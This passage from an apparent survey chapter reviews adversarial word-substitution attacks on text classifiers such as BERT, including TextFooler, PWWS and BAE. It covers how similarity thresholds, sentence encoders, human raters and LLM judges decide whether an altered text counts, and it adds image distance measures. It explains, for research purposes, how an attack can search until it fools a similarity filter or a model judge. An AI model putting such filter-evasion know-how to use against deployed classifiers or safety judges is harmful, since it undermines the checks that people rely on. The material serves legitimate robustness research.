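Using the angle solves the first problem, since 45° and 45° add up to 90°. So does scaling every vector to length 1 and taking the Euclidean distance, which equals √(2 − 2cos) and gives 0.765 for each half of the turn and 1.414 for the whole. Neither is quite a metric on texts, because two different texts can have the same embedding. For a single comparison, all of these measures accept the same texts when their thresholds are equivalent. For example, a Euclidean distance of at most η between unit vectors is equivalent to a cosine of at least 1 − η²/2.

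The choice between the angle and 1 − cos matters when an attack makes several changes and checks each version against the one before it. According to Chiang and Lee, BAE does this with a cosine similarity threshold of 0.936, which lets the embedding vector turn by about 20.6 degrees per step. Four such turns in the same direction add up to 82 degrees, which reduces the similarity to the original to 0.13. The four scores of 1 − cos add up to only 0.26, but the score between the original and the final version is 0.87. Successive replacements need not all turn the vector the same way, but the rule doesn't prevent this. Comparing every version with the original, as TextFooler does, avoids the problem.

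Benfield and colleagues train a spam filter against a simulated spammer who may move an email's embedding as long as its cosine similarity to the original stays above a threshold. They state that the permitted vectors form a non-convex set. This raises a different mathematical difficulty, because many methods for finding the worst attack require a convex set, which contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.

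Their proof, however, only covers negative thresholds. For example, with an original at (1, 0) and a threshold of −0.6, the vectors (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87) are both permitted, but the point halfway between them is not permitted because it points in the opposite direction from the original. With a positive threshold, the permitted vectors form a cone around the original, which is convex. Their experiments used thresholds of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, so this non-convexity does not arise there.

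### Which replacements pass

A threshold can only filter the replacements that an attack generates, so Chiang and Lee examined the replacements as well as the filters. They studied 4,140 successful PWWS attacks on a BERT classifier of AG's News items. WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but PWWS takes them from all senses. For example, "commend" is a synonym for the sense of "recommend" used in "I highly recommend it", but "urge" is a synonym for a different sense. In one news item, the attack changed a scientist who had analysed a politician's blood into one who had analysed his "lineage".

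PWWS replaced 26,600 words. It replaced 5,398 of them (20.2 per cent) with a synonym for the right sense, 75.4 per cent with a synonym for a wrong sense, and about 3.8 per cent with a different form of the same word, such as a noun in place of a verb. A table in the appendix gives the share of right-sense synonyms as 16.2 per cent for the same replacements. Both figures are estimates because a program guessed the sense of each word, but by either figure most of the replacements were not synonyms in context.

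The other sources of candidates were no better. Chiang and Lee took the words that TextFooler had changed in the same kind of news items and used each of three methods to generate 30 candidates. The table gives the average number of each type.

| Source of candidates | Right-sense synonyms | Wrong-sense synonyms | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted GloVe | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
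| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

For "team", the counter-fitted neighbours included "squad" but also "computer", "appliance" and "chore". The "everything else" group may contain some usable replacements that WordNet does not list, and Chiang and Lee did not ask people to rate them.

They then tested whether a threshold on word similarity could separate good replacements (synonyms with the right sense) from bad ones. A strict threshold accepts few bad replacements but also rejects many good ones. Precision is the share of accepted replacements that are good, and recall is the share of good replacements that the threshold accepts. Plotting precision against recall for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is 1 for a perfect filter and about 0.5 for guessing in this test.

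| Right-sense synonyms against | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Wrong-sense synonyms | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The result for antonyms is good because counter-fitting had already pushed known antonyms apart. Embeddings without counter-fitting may not do as well. Wrong-sense synonyms are harder to remove because GloVe gives each word a single vector, whatever the sentence, so "recommend" and "urge" get the same score in a film review as in travel advice.

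Sentence encoders use the context, but they did worse on antonyms. Chiang and Lee replaced one to ten words per news item, using one type of replacement at a time, and measured similarity to the original with USE. As the number of replacements grew, the average similarity fell almost equally for antonyms and synonyms. Synonyms for the wrong sense of a word scored as well as synonyms for the right sense. Even with random common words, the average stayed above roughly 0.80, not far below the thresholds of around 0.85 that many attacks use. The scores for individual sentences overlapped so much that no single threshold could separate good replacements from bad ones. Encoding the whole item instead of 15 words raised all the scores further.

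The choice of encoder had some effect. Two small encoders trained on STS-B, a set of sentence pairs that people had scored for similarity, separated antonyms from synonyms better on average, though one still had trouble with wrong-sense synonyms. Two encoders that were stronger on general tests, all-MiniLM-L12-v2 and all-mpnet-base-v2, behaved much like USE, although the first had been trained on a billion pairs of texts. Chiang and Lee suggest that most encoders have had little training on sentences that share nearly all their words but differ in meaning, and recommend encoders built to detect such differences. All of these models date from 2022 or earlier, so the results do not show how current models treat antonyms or negation.

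Raising the threshold favors other forms of the same word over true synonyms, because those forms score higher. TextFooler-Adj, with thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98, changed "Recall Vote" to "Recall Voted" and "world oil market" to "world oil marketed". It also runs a grammar checker, LanguageTool, which should have caught these errors. Chiang and Lee tested LanguageTool on 1,039 items it had passed as correct. They put an average of 4.37 verbs per item into the wrong form, and it reported an average of 0.97 errors.

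They count a replacement as good only if it keeps the meaning of the sentence, which is stricter than keeping the true label. A news item about a rise in share prices is still business news if "rise" becomes "fall". Many of the bad replacements on AG's News are therefore probably still fair, if odd, tests of a topic classifier. In film reviews, where the label depends on the writer's opinion, the same kind of swap could change the true label.

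### Fooling the similarity model

If a similarity model decides whether an altered text is acceptable, a successful attack may have fooled that model instead of the classifier. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) calls an input second-order if the similarity model wrongly accepts it as having the same meaning as the original. A first-order example fools the classifier after the similarity model has correctly accepted it.

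One of his examples comes from a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence says that two bearded men are sitting side by side, and the second says "Two men are sitting down". An attack changes the second to "Two women are standing down". The classifier correctly switches its answer from "follows" to "contradicts", but the change passes the USE similarity check, so the usual scoring counts the correct answer as an error.

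To find out how easily this happens, Morris attacked the similarity models directly by replacing words with antonyms from WordNet. The language model GPT-2 screened out antonyms that were too unlikely in context. The attack succeeds if it changes at least three words while the similarity stays above the threshold. In one film review, it replaced "please" with "displease", "love" with "hate" and "young" with "old". For comparison, Morris ran an ordinary attack that tries to fool a classifier by replacing words with WordNet synonyms, with the same similarity model as a filter.

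A good filter should let the ordinary attack succeed often before the antonym attack begins to succeed. Morris varied the threshold and plotted the ordinary attack's success rate against the antonym attack's. He then divided the area under the curve by the product of the two attacks' highest success rates to get a score between 0 and 1. In his example, the area is 0.105 and the highest rates are 0.7 and 0.3, so the score is 0.105/0.21, or 0.5. A useless filter, which lets all the antonym changes through at once, scores 0.

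He tested USE and BERTScore with three classifiers on each of three data sets, using 100 examples for each attack. Each cell in the table gives the score for USE, then for BERTScore.

| Data set | BERT | ALBERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.730 / 0.590 | 0.678 / 0.569 | 0.721 / 0.575 |
| SST-2 (opinions in film reviews) | 0.423 / 0.290 | 0.464 / 0.407 | 0.511 / 0.405 |
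| Rotten Tomatoes (opinions in film reviews) | 0.383 / 0.382 | 0.427 / 0.388 | 0.466 / 0.448 |

USE did better than BERTScore in all nine cases, though by only 0.001 in one of them. This was surprising because BERTScore had agreed better with people's ratings of machine translations. Morris calls USE an effective filter in his summary, but also says that neither model scored especially well. Both did worst on film reviews, where a change of meaning is most likely to matter.

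Morris also found that the ordinary attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack at any threshold. He takes this as a sign that most published adversarial examples may be genuine errors by the classifier, but the comparison is weak evidence for that. The antonym attack needs three replacements that have antonyms in WordNet and fit the context, while the ordinary attack can succeed with a single synonym. The ordinary attack also counts every synonym replacement that passes the filter as harmless. Chiang and Lee later found that most of PWWS's WordNet replacements had the wrong sense, so some of Morris's first-order examples were probably second-order ones. GPT-2 would have removed some of these, but a wrong-sense word can still be likely in its context.

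### Close in one embedding, far in another

The similarity model and the classifier usually have different embeddings, so a change that hardly moves the input's vector in the similarity model may move it a long way in the classifier. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) calculates how far it moves in the classifier when the change is small.

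The similarity model, called the proxy, maps a text x to an embedding e_P(x) of length 1, and the target, which is the model under attack, maps x to e_M(x). The attacker may use any x' with ‖e_P(x') − e_P(x)‖ ≤ η, where η is the budget. Text changes in discrete steps, so the analysis replaces the possible paraphrases near x with a continuous set of small changes u. Each u moves the proxy embedding by about J_P u and the target embedding by about J_M u, where the matrices J_P and J_M (Jacobians) give how strongly each embedding responds to each kind of change.

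The attacker wants the largest movement in the target for a given movement in the proxy. With A = J_Mᵀ J_M and B = J_Pᵀ J_P, the squared movements are uᵀAu and uᵀBu, and the best possible ratio is

λ* = max (uᵀAu) / (uᵀBu).

This number is the largest generalised eigenvalue of A and B. The target vector can move by up to η√λ*.

Suppose there are only two kinds of change. One unit of the first moves both vectors by 1. One unit of the second moves the proxy vector by 0.1 and the target vector by 2, in a different direction from the first. The squared ratio is 1 for the first kind and (2/0.1)², or 400, for the second, so λ* is 400. With a budget of 0.1, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.995, the attacker can move the target vector by 0.1 × √400, or 2. If some change moved the target vector without moving the proxy vector, the ratio would have no upper limit.

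A large movement flips the prediction only if it takes the vector across the classifier's decision boundary. Let w be the unit vector at right angles to the boundary, and let γ_w(x) be the distance from e_M(x) to the boundary. The quantity

Σ_w(x) = wᵀ J_M B⁻¹ J_Mᵀ w

is the square of the largest possible movement along w for each unit of budget. In this simplified model, the attacker can flip the prediction exactly when

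η√Σ_w(x) > γ_w(x).

In words, for the prediction to flip, the budget times the classifier's sensitivity must exceed the text's distance from the boundary. Suppose the boundary in the example is 0.5 away. With a budget of 0.1, the text can move by 2 if w points along the second kind of movement, so the prediction flips, but only by 0.1 if w points along the first, so the prediction holds. Σ_w(x) can never exceed λ*, so a text that satisfies η√λ* ≤ γ_w(x) is safe whichever way w points.

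Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested this on 190 sentences that FinBERT, a sentiment classifier for financial news, had classified correctly. They used the encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 as the proxy. The median λ* was about 110 times Σ_w(x) when they allowed mixtures of words as changes, and about 30 times when they estimated the movements from generated paraphrases. FinBERT's vectors could therefore move much further than its predictions depended on, so λ* is a very cautious guide to safety.

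The flip condition was too pessimistic. At the largest budgets, it predicted that about 97 per cent of the sentences could be flipped, but the paraphrases, up to 40 for each sentence, flipped only about 39 per cent. Part of the gap comes from the small number of paraphrases and part from using a linear approximation of the embeddings. In a test with mixtures of words, this approximation held up to a budget of about 0.03, or a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Every generated paraphrase was farther from the original sentence than that, with a distance of at least about 0.25, or a cosine similarity of at most about 0.97.

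The formula did better at ranking sentences. The smallest budget that it predicts for a flip is γ_w(x)/√Σ_w(x). In pairs where a paraphrase within the median budget could flip only one of the two sentences, that sentence had the lower predicted budget about 91 per cent of the time.

The analysis assumes that a change preserves meaning if it moves the proxy vector only slightly. But in Chiang and Lee's tests, several encoders, including one from the same family as the proxy, gave antonyms and synonyms similar scores. For example, replacing "profits rose" with "profits fell" should move a financial classifier's vector far. If the proxy vector barely moves, λ* is large and the flip condition may well hold, even though the classifier is right to change its answer.

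## Where human readers put the cut-off

The attacks compared in the previous section require a minimum sentence similarity between 0.7 and 0.98. The right threshold depends on which changes readers would accept, and this can't be derived from the cosine formula. Researchers therefore show people pairs of texts with known similarity scores, ask a question about each pair, and look for the score at which the answers become favourable. The resulting threshold depends heavily on the question they ask.

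### Four constraints on an altered text

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) group the requirements that attacks place on an altered text into four constraints. They illustrate each constraint with a rewrite of "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that breaks it.

| Constraint | Requirement | A line that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | the meaning stays the same | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
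| Grammaticality | the change adds no grammatical errors | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
| Overlap | most of the characters stay the same | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Non-suspicion | the text looks unmodified | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

Different attackers need different constraints. Someone who disguises a plagiarised essay has to keep it grammatical. Someone who distributes illegal copies of a document may not need to hide the alterations, since the readers know about them and don't mind. Attacks that misspell words usually limit the number of edits instead of requiring the text to stay grammatical.

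None of the four constraints requires the true label to stay the same. Attack designers usually rely on the semantics constraint to preserve the label, but Morris and colleagues mention a case where it fails. If the task is to sort passages into modern and early modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct answer. In most tasks, a substitution is more likely to change the meaning but not the correct answer, as when "rise" becomes "fall" in a news item labeled as business.

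### From ratings to a threshold

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, included a small test of whether altered texts kept their meaning. Judges marked each text as similar to the original (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The average was 0.91 for 100 film reviews and 0.86 for 100 SNLI examples, so TextFooler's filters seemed strict enough.

Morris and colleagues object to asking raters whether two texts are "similar", because people tend to call sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when one changed word has altered the meaning. The researchers instead showed crowd workers both texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and asked them to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) whether "the changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning". Ten workers rated each text, with 100 texts for each combination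 of attack and data set. The researchers proposed an average rating of at least 4 ("agree") as the standard.

The average rating was 3.28 for TextFooler's changes and 2.70 for those by GeneticAttack, which repeatedly combines altered texts and keeps those that come closest to fooling the model. For short film reviews alone, TextFooler averaged 3.37, or about 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, far below the 0.91 reported in its own paper. The texts in the two studies had fooled different models, so the wording of the question may not explain the whole gap.

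TextFooler did not do well on the other constraints either. Its changes increased the number of grammatical errors LanguageTool found in half of its texts, compared with 32 per cent of GeneticAttack's. Workers shown a mix of real film reviews and reviews altered by TextFooler told them apart 69.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

To find better thresholds, Morris and colleagues first asked workers to rate whether exchanging one word for another generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. They grouped the word pairs by cosine similarity, in steps of 0.02, and compared the average rating of each group. They chose a minimum of 0.9, while TextFooler's minimum is 0.5. Keeping that value fixed, they ran the attack with sentence thresholds of 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, and workers rated 100 altered texts from each run. For the sentence threshold, they chose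 0.98, at which the average answer was "agree".

The resulting attack, which also uses LanguageTool as a filter, is TextFooler-Adj from the previous section. Its sentence threshold of 0.98 applies to similarity scores from a BERT encoder trained to judge sentence similarity. The original TextFooler uses USE instead, so the two sentence thresholds are not on the same scale.

A threshold based on average scores can be right for an attack as a whole but wrong for many of its texts. If 60 texts scored 5 and 40 scored 2.5, the average would be 4, but two in five texts would score below that. The workers also disagreed with each other. On average, only about five or six of the ten who rated a pair chose the most popular of the five answers.

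### The same model under two thresholds

The table compares TextFooler with TextFooler-Adj. Both attacked BERT models trained for each task. IMDB contains long film reviews, Yelp contains reviews of businesses, and MNLI is like SNLI but has more varied sentences. Workers did not rate the last two data sets.

| Data set | Meaning preserved (1–5), before → after | Attack success, before → after |
|---|---|---|
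| IMDB | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | 94.5% → 7.2% |
| MNLI | not rated | 95.1% → 14.8% |

BERT performs its task equally well in both columns. On IMDB, it withstands the attack on 15 per cent of reviews by one standard and 86 per cent by the other, so a success rate is meaningful only alongside the threshold used. Even under the stricter standard, the average rating on Yelp is just under 4, slightly short of the target.

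Morris and colleagues then removed one filter at a time. Without the grammar checker, the success rate rose by less than two percentage points on every data set. Without the sentence threshold, it rose to between 22.9 and 45.0 per cent. Without the word threshold, it rose to between 52.9 and 87.1 per cent. The highest rate was on IMDB, where the attack did slightly better than the original TextFooler even with the sentence threshold still set at 0.98. That fits the finding that sentence encoders give synonyms and antonyms overlapping scores.

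Looser filters can also make one attack look better than another. TextFooler's published success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's. To see why, Morris and colleagues combined each attack's search method with each set of filters on 1,000 film reviews. With TextFooler's filters, TextFooler's search succeeded in 91.1 per cent of cases and the genetic search in 95.0 per cent. With the strict filters, the figures were 10.6 and 12.0 per cent. Changing the search method shifted the success rate by at most four percentage points, while changing the filters shifted it by more than 80. The genetic search succeeded slightly more often with both sets of filters, though it needed over 40 times as many queries to the model.

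The strict filters block some changes that BERT responded to correctly. One film review called its subject "always watchable yet hardly memorable". When TextFooler replaced "hardly" with "just", BERT changed its answer from negative to positive, which is a defensible label for the new sentence. TextFooler-Adj found no successful change to this review, but it did succeed with one that began "Skip the film". Changing "film" to "films" was enough to turn BERT's answer from negative to positive, which is plainly an error.

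The threshold also determines what a defender can train on. TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples from 9,595 training reviews, while the stricter TextFooler-Adj produced only 825. Adding TextFooler's examples to the training data slightly lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary reviews, and adding TextFooler-Adj's slightly raised it. Neither set made the model significantly more robust to the two attacks.

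Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, judged word-replacement attacks even more harshly. They asked people about individual replacements and used the answers to estimate that 96 to 99 per cent of the texts altered by the four attacks they studied did not keep their meaning. Such high figures are less surprising if one bad replacement is enough to spoil a text. If readers accepted each replacement with an independent probability of one half, only one text in 32 would survive five of them. Like Morris and colleagues, they conclude that BERT is much more robust than the attack literature suggests.

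### Asking for the label instead

Both studies ask whether the meaning survives, although a fair test of a sentiment classifier only needs the label to survive.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a larger survey, in which 378 adults judged more than 3,000 texts. The texts were reviews of at most 50 words from IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp, and they included the successful results of nine word-replacement attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Participants first saw texts without the originals and labelled each as positive or negative and as human-written or computer-altered. Later they saw altered texts next to the originals and rated whether the meaning survived, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes").

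| Attack | Correct label | Meaning preserved (1–4) | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 2.58 | 59.1% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.09 | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 2.67 | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 | 63.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 1.99 | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 55.9% |
| All altered texts | 71.86% | 2.11 | 60.33% |
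| Original texts | 88.78% | not asked | 21.43% |

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put 28.14 per cent of the adversarial examples in a different class from the original. Participants also disagreed with the recorded label on 11.22 per cent of the unaltered texts, so the alterations account for only about 17 points of that figure. For the top four attacks in the table, the difference from the original texts was not statistically significant.

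The lowest scores, 55.4 per cent, are close to what guessing would give. BAE and CLARE replace words with a language model's predictions, which can read naturally but change the meaning, since "hate" fits "I … this movie" as well as "like" does. BAE's texts aroused less suspicion than those of any other attack except FGA, so a filter that tested only whether a text looks unmodified would favour BAE even though its labels are nearly worthless.

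The ratings collected by Morris and colleagues largely agree with this table about TextFooler, although the attack looks poor in the first and good in the second. Its score for preserved meaning here is 2.47 out of 4, between "somehow" and "almost", and in the earlier study it was 3.28 out of 5. On a scale where the lowest rating is 0 and the highest is 1, these scores are 0.49 and 0.57, so both studies found the meaning only partly intact. Yet readers gave the correct label to 85.9 per cent of TextFooler's texts, only about three points fewer than for unaltered texts. One of its changes turned "Great character interaction" into "Gargantuan character interaction", which is odd English and has a different meaning, but few readers would take it as criticism.

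Most of TextFooler's successes are therefore invalid if a change must preserve meaning, but most are genuine errors by the classifier if it only has to preserve the correct label. The label is the right test for someone measuring a sentiment classifier's mistakes. If the label is the test, the fall from 85.0 to 13.9 per cent exaggerates BERT's robustness, because the strict filters also discard many fair tests. Meaning matters more for an attacker with a message to get across, such as a spammer. Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants gave answers that connect the two, and FGA, IGA and TextFooler scored high on both, but Kuleshov scored well on labels and only moderately on meaning.

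The number of answers participants can choose from also affects the result. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, asked separately whether an altered text was a good paraphrase, how natural it was, and whether its sentiment was positive, negative or impossible to tell. In Yelp reviews of up to 50 words, 86 per cent of the answers for unaltered texts matched the original sentiment. For texts altered by a strong version of TextFooler, 69 per cent matched, 21 per cent were the opposite, and 10 per cent were "cannot tell". Without a "cannot tell" option, participants who are unsure have to guess, and half of their guesses will count as correct. A score of 55 per cent for BAE may therefore mean that it reversed the sentiment of nearly half of the reviews, or that it left many of them unreadable.

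Dyrmishi and colleagues also tested whether the share of changed words, which ranged up to 40 per cent, predicts validity, and found no significant correlation between that share and how often people gave the correct label. Readers did find texts with more changes more suspicious, less clear and less faithful to the original meaning. The lack of correlation is more striking because FGA and IGA, two of the attacks whose texts people labelled correctly most often, never changed more than 20 per cent of the words, which by itself should have made small changes look safer.

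Xu and colleagues limited a version of HotFlip to replacing one whole word per review. Readers' answers matched the original sentiment 44 per cent of the time and were the opposite 40 per cent of the time. When the researchers allowed more replacements to fool the classifier more often, the share of matching answers rose to 57 per cent. With only one replacement, the attack probably has to change the word that carries the opinion. Each figure comes from only 50 texts, but limiting the number of changed words did not preserve the label here.

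### Language models as judges

Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models in place of human raters. These models can compare two whole sentences in context and generate an explanation for the result.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 pairs of texts with the changed words marked. They asked it to analyse the difference briefly and then score how well the meaning was preserved, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (identical). In a pilot study, they calculated each attack's success rate three times: once counting every change of prediction, once counting only the changes that people accepted as valid, and once counting only those that GPT-4 accepted.

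| Attack | All successes | Accepted by people | Accepted by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 80.1% | 45.2% | 39.7% |
| BAE | 99.6% | 11.7% | 13.3% |
| PWWS | 87.6% | 29.0% | 29.1% |
| TextFooler | 98.8% | 17.8% | 20.0% |
| Fast Alzantot (FGA) | 94.3% | 28.8% | 35.3% |

GPT-4 came within seven points of the human figure for every attack. Its scores for single texts matched the human ones in 72 per cent of cases and were within one point in 99 per cent. A one-point difference can still change whether a text passes, because a text that scores 2 with one judge and 3 with the other meets a threshold of 3 only with the second. The human raters were five of the paper's authors, working from the same instructions as GPT-4.

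Zhou and colleagues used about 13,000 examples scored by GPT-4 to train a much smaller model, AVLLM, to do the same scoring. It matched the human scores exactly in 86 per cent of cases, more often than GPT-4 did. With AVLLM as the judge, an attack's success rate still depends on the threshold. TextFooler's success rate against BERT on short film reviews was 93.9 per cent with no minimum score, 50.3 per cent with a minimum of 2, and 16.0 per cent with a minimum of 3.

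These figures come from discarding bad examples after the attack has finished. If AVLLM checks every candidate during the search instead, the attack can keep looking until one passes. TextFooler's success rate with a minimum score of 3 was then 58.0 per cent, on a smaller sample. Some of the gain is real, but some comes from texts that AVLLM wrongly accepted. Averaged over four attacks on film reviews, the success rate with AVLLM in the search was 52.3 per cent, but it fell to 37.8 per cent after a check by GPT-4, the model whose scores AVLLM was trained to imitate. GPT-4 therefore rejected more than a quarter of the texts that AVLLM had accepted. Searching against a model judge, like searching against a sentence encoder, turns up texts that the judge accepts by mistake.

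*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) measured agreement on a different question. Two annotators checked a model's decisions about whether attacked texts meant the same as the originals. Agreement on 150 examples was 0.680 and 0.639 in Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if two judges each accept 80 per cent of pairs, they would agree on 68 per cent by chance, so a kappa of 0.68 means they actually agree on about 90 per cent.

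The best evidence on labels comes from *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), which used 529 pairs of reviews that crowd workers had edited to change an opinion about food or service. The open model gpt-oss-120b agreed with the human majority in 92 per cent of pairs on whether the label had changed, while a single worker agreed with the majority of the others in 90 to 91 per cent. Another open model, Qwen3-32B, agreed in only 77 to 84 per cent, mostly because it reported changes that the workers had not seen. A stricter acceptance rule, which also covered fluency and other changes of meaning, rejected half of the edits that were correct by the human labels. A good model can therefore replace a single reader in judging whether a label has changed, at least on edits that people wrote without trying to fool anyone.

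Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o label altered texts that had fooled BERT, and measured the consistency rate, which is the share to which GPT-4o gave the original label. For their own attack, LBA, the rate was 66.2 per cent on short film reviews, 87.4 per cent on news, 94.7 per cent on Yelp and 91.9 per cent on IMDB. Across five attacks and the two sets of film reviews, the rate was within about four points of the volunteers' accuracy. But the volunteers read texts from attacks with a larger query budget, so this comparison does not test whether GPT-4o and the volunteers would agree about any particular text.

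A language model used as a judge may also make the same mistake as the model under attack. Suppose an attack changes a classifier's answer on 100 reviews, and 80 of them keep their true label. A perfect judge would confirm 80 errors. If the altered words mislead the judge on 20 of those 80, it will confirm only 60 errors and treat the other 20 as reviews whose sentiment really changed, so the classifier will look more robust than it is. A judge that overlooks real changes in sentiment will count correct answers as errors.

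The risk is realistic for GPT-4o. Guo and colleagues also attacked a small model from the same family, and changed its answer on 71.7 per cent of short film reviews and 50.7 per cent of Yelp reviews. In some cases the edit no doubt changed the review's opinion, so the new answer was correct, but a model whose answers change this easily is an uncertain guide to the true label. Zhou and colleagues ask instead whether two texts mean the same. This probably reduces the risk, because the judge sees the original and doesn't repeat the classifier's task.

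More capable judges will make fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain may be harder to catch by comparing models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to give the same wrong answers, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Adding a different kind of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of language models and models built for grading were correlated, and that combining the two brought only small gains.

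A model that agrees closely with people on ordinary texts may not do so on attacked ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges that decide whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, and found that they did little better than chance under attack, despite high agreement with people on standard test sets. Anyone who uses a model to filter adversarial texts should therefore have people label a random sample of both the accepted and the rejected texts. A sample of the accepted texts alone would miss genuine errors that the model wrongly rejected.

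## Distances for images, sound and other signals

Images, sound recordings and sensor readings are vectors, so norms apply to them directly, but distance in a norm often doesn't match how different two signals look or sound to people. Two pictures that look alike can be far apart in a norm, and two pictures of different things can be close together, so a small distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for looking alike.

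### Near in a norm, different to the eye

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested whether a small distance between two images is enough for them to look similar to people. They ran three online studies, one each for L0, L2 and L∞, with 399 participants in total. Each participant classified 25 small images, choosing from ten labels.

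One group saw unaltered images. A second saw adversarial images that fooled a network trained to resist attacks but were not meant to mislead people. A third saw images about as close to the originals as the second group's, but designed to mislead both people and the network. For the L0 study, a researcher made the third group's images by hand, changing as few pixels of each handwritten digit as possible. For the other two studies, a program chose changes that damaged the visible structure of a photograph. The table gives the share of labels that were correct.

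| Measure and images | Distance from original | Unaltered | Made to fool the network | Made to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, digits | under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, photographs | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, photographs | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

People misread almost all of the hand-edited digits, with an average confidence of 4.19 out of 5. The results for photographs depend more on the threshold. An L∞ limit of 0.1 is more than three times the 8/255 (about 0.03) common in later work, and the researchers chose the L2 limit of 6 themselves. They accept that a lower threshold might make it impossible to fool people, but note that it could also exclude genuine adversarial examples.

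Two unedited images of different digits can also be closer to each other than one of them is to a noisy copy of itself. Goodfellow gives the example of a 7 and a 9 from the standard collection that are only 3.21 apart in the L2 norm. Changing every pixel of the 7 by 0.3 would move it by 8.4 but leave it readable. The L∞ norm does better here because it puts the noisy 7 only 0.3 from the original and the 9 0.996 away.

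In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested every Lp norm at once. They analysed the answers of 42 people who pressed a key to strengthen a change to a photograph, step by step, until they noticed it. In a picture of a cat, one change affected 288 red values scattered at random, and another affected 288 red values around the eyes. Each step moved every affected value by one brightness level, so after the same number of steps the two changes were the same size in every Lp norm. The median participant noticed the change around the eyes after 37 steps and the scattered one after 62, a difference that no Lp norm can explain.

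### A shift of one pixel

Two pictures can look alike without being a small distance apart, as when one is a copy of the other moved sideways by one pixel. In a strip of eight pixels with one bright line, (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), moving the line one place to the right changes two pixels by 1 each, so the L2 distance is √2, or about 1.41. Moving it five places gives the same distance, because a norm compares each pixel only with the pixel at the same position. Erasing the line gives a smaller distance, 1.

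The same happens in photographs. Sharif and colleagues discuss two slightly shifted and rotated pictures that look much like their originals but differ from them in at least 3,010 of 3,072 values. Their L2 distances from the originals are at least 15.83, well over twice the limit in the experiment above.

Ghildyal and Liu (2022), in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, showed 30 people pairs of images side by side and asked whether the two were the same. Participants answered "same" for 93.3 per cent of identical pairs, 80.7 per cent of pairs with a one-pixel shift and 56.0 per cent of pairs with a two-pixel shift. They knew that there might be a shift, so they were probably more alert than an ordinary viewer. Classifiers can be more sensitive than people. In an experiment that Ghildyal and Liu cite, a one-pixel shift changed a network's top answer for 30 per cent of 1,000 images.

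A defence based on a norm can fail to stop an attack that few people would notice. According to *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), models trained to resist small L∞ changes still fail on small rotations and shifts.

### Structure, transport and warping

The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares small windows of two images. For each window it multiplies three factors, which compare average brightness μ, contrast (the standard deviation σ) and the pattern of light and dark:

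SSIM = [2μμ′ / (μ² + μ′²)] × [2σσ′ / (σ² + σ′²)] × [cov / (σσ′)].

Here cov is the covariance, which is positive if the two windows are bright in the same places. Programs add small constants to avoid dividing by zero. Identical windows score 1.

Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, treats brightness as mass that can be moved between pixels. It is the lowest total of mass times distance moved needed to turn one image into the other, the same calculation as Word Mover's Distance with pixels in place of words. The table applies both measures to the strip, treated as a single window.

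| Change to the bright line | L2 | SSIM | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| moves one pixel | 1.41 | −0.14 | 1 |
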